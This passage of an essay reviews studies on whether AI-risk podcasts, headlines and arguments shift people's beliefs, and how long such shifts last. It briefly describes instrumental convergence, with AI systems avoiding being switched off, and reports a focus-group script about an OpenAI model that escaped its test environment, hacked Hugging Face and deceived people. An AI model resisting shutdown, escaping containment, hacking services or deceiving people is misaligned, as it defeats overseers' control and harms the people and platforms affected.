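Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those he had emailed. He asked how well they knew several AI safety concepts, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew least about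 it were more likely to say that others overstate the catastrophic risks.

Another idea was scalable oversight, ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew it at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

These results don't show that hearing the arguments would convince the others. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Worry may also lead to knowledge, since people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about it.

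About ten of the respondents were AI safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship that Field also belonged to. They need to know these terms for their work. They also averaged 1.6 on a five-point scale of agreement that people overstate the risks, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. The correlation is so weak that even this small group could account for much of it.

Field also tested the effect of exposure directly by giving each respondent one of four short texts at random. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a *Wired* article that didn't mention existential risk. Respondents became slightly more concerned, but the changes were too small to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text, so the test could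 easily have missed a moderate effect.

The written comments suggest why a better explanation might not persuade some experts. One respondent complained that the text extended a line on a graph, and said anyone with "a scientific brain" knows trends can't predict the future. That person understood the argument but rejected one of its steps, so a podcast would have to defend that step rather than repeat the conclusion.

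### Texts, headlines and focus groups

The largest experiments used much shorter material than a podcast. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three randomised tests run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines with opening lines about AI threatening human existence. Others saw headlines about present harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none.

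The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, equivalent to one person in four moving up one step. On a ten-point scale, the effect was about 0.3 points and was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. They reported no follow-up, so the effect may have disappeared within days.

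They also tested AI ethics researchers' complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and found no consistent evidence that it does. Participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they saw. This is reassuring for makers of safety podcasts, but the result only covers the public's worries after reading a few headlines. It doesn't show whether officials or journalists pay less attention to present harms when they are also considering extinction.

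A smaller poll by AI Impacts, a group known for its surveys of AI researchers, asked for probabilities, as the Harvard study did. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes how about 570 Americans reacted to one of ten written arguments for AI risk, or to a control. In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%, which presumably means percentage points. Some of the change was probably noise, because people found the control text, which argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, about as compelling as the arguments for AI risk.

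In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. This fits older research on persuasion, which found that speakers could weaken their own case by raising objections without answering them. At Harvard, Soares could answer each of Kestin's objections, and far more people raised their estimates than lowered them. A host who wants to persuade newcomers should therefore leave enough time to answer objections, though one who wants them to weigh the question for themselves might be content with either result.

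Effects are much larger when people judge for themselves whether their views changed. Wilson had 100 people spend about three minutes reading one of four texts on AI risk, and 79% said afterwards that it had made them more concerned. He didn't measure their concern beforehand or use a control group, and 20 of the participants were his friends and family. The gap between his 79% and the 20% who raised their estimates in the AI Impacts poll is a good reason to be careful with claims from listeners who write to a show to say it changed their minds.

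#### Which messages work

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, researchers who want stronger public pressure for AI regulation showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Of the six themes tested, messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last. The study only ranked the themes against each other, so all six might have changed people's beliefs, or none. The ranking does suggest that an episode title about extinction will attract fewer unconcerned people than one about their children.

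AI Impacts' respondents were least moved by the argument that experts are worried, which podcasts often use. One reader plausibly suggested that some respondents may have lowered their estimates towards the experts' number, because the text gave 5% as an example of experts' estimate of the risk of extinction and half of the respondents had started at 11% or higher.

Citing authorities also failed to convince some focus groups in the summer of 2026. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which people reacted to a script about AI risk as they heard it. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model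 had escaped its test environment that summer, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and deceived people. Most participants had never heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and catastrophic risks that had sounded like scaremongering in the first round now seemed plausible.

Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time and gave no sample sizes, so the incident may not explain the whole effect. But the skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project had also said they wanted to see AI do something dangerous before they would worry. A podcast that describes a real incident in detail may persuade such listeners, and conservatives, more than another famous guest with a high estimate of the risk.

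#### What a proper test would need

Some of the tools for testing podcasts already exist. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, has asked people to rate their concern about AI from 0 to 10 before and after they saw news items about existential risk. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026) is a registered plan for a randomised test of short videos about AI and jobs, with 1,500 participants. The control group was to watch a video about the Coase theorem, an economic idea unrelated to AI. Bottan and Preuss planned to run the test in June but haven't posted results.

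A researcher could do the same with a podcast by randomly assigning people to an episode about AI risk or an equally long one on another topic. The results would show how the episode affects people who are paid to finish it. To measure the effect on a show's real audience, the researcher would also have to survey new subscribers before their first episode, which is much harder.

### How long a change lasts

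Follow-up studies of persuasion on other subjects suggest that much of any change in belief fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a chatbot for about nine minutes on average. A month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate change in their opinions remained.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured persuasion after a longer delay in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They had people discuss British policy issues by text with an AI or with a human persuader, such as a champion debater or a professional canvasser. In September 2026 they questioned 2,782 of these people again, in most cases about ten months after the discussion. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

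If the 12-point rise among Harvard's newcomers faded at these rates, four or five points would remain after a month and less than two after ten months. The comparison is rough because extinction may be more memorable than a policy on trains or taxes, and because the Harvard newcomers had chosen to hear about it, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants.

Podcasts have one advantage over a single talk or chat because listeners come back. A subscriber who hears a related argument every week is less likely to forget it, and Hackenburg and colleagues think the effect of AI persuasion may also depend on how often people talk to the AI. Someone who watches ten minutes of a recommended video and never returns is more like their participants.

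Podcasts also can't respond to the listener. The chatbots in the 2025 study were 41% to 52% more persuasive in conversation than with a fixed message. A podcast guest has to guess why listeners are unconvinced, and will guess wrong for many of them.

### Listeners who already agree

An episode can change a listener's confidence in her estimate without changing the estimate. At Harvard, 35% of people became more confident in their estimates and 8% became less confident. The share who felt very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. Confidence rose most among newcomers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. They had spent about an hour on the question, which specialists have disagreed about for years.

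Kestin and Soares see the extra confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. It could equally reflect the overconfidence that Nguyen associates with bubbles. If each episode makes regular listeners more confident without giving them new reasons, their mistaken beliefs will become harder to correct.

Listeners may also gain knowledge, which is AXRP's purpose, but nobody seems to have measured this with anything like an exam. Asking people whether they learned something is a poor substitute. When Hackenburg and colleagues checked persuaders' claims, they found that false claims were linked as strongly as true ones to people's sense of having learned a lot, and about as strongly to persuasion. A listener who heard Tegmark's wrong figure for American thalidomide victims may well have felt better informed. A fairer test would ask subscribers to explain instrumental convergence,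 or to state the best objection to it, and compare their answers with those of people who had just signed up.

Career choice may be the most important outcome for a show like The 80,000 Hours Podcast, and people who work on global risks say the show influenced their careers. A listener can change jobs because of an episode without changing her mind about AI. She may have thought for years that the risk was serious, then heard a guest describe a job she could do. Researchers would need to survey careers as well as beliefs to count both her and a lawyer who became worried about AI but kept his job.

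Persuasion's effect on what people do can be as temporary as its effect on what they believe. In another of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, professional canvassers persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, but the canvassing had no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. However, a listener who starts a job in AI safety a few months after hearing an episode can stay in it for years, long after the episode's effect on her beliefs has faded.
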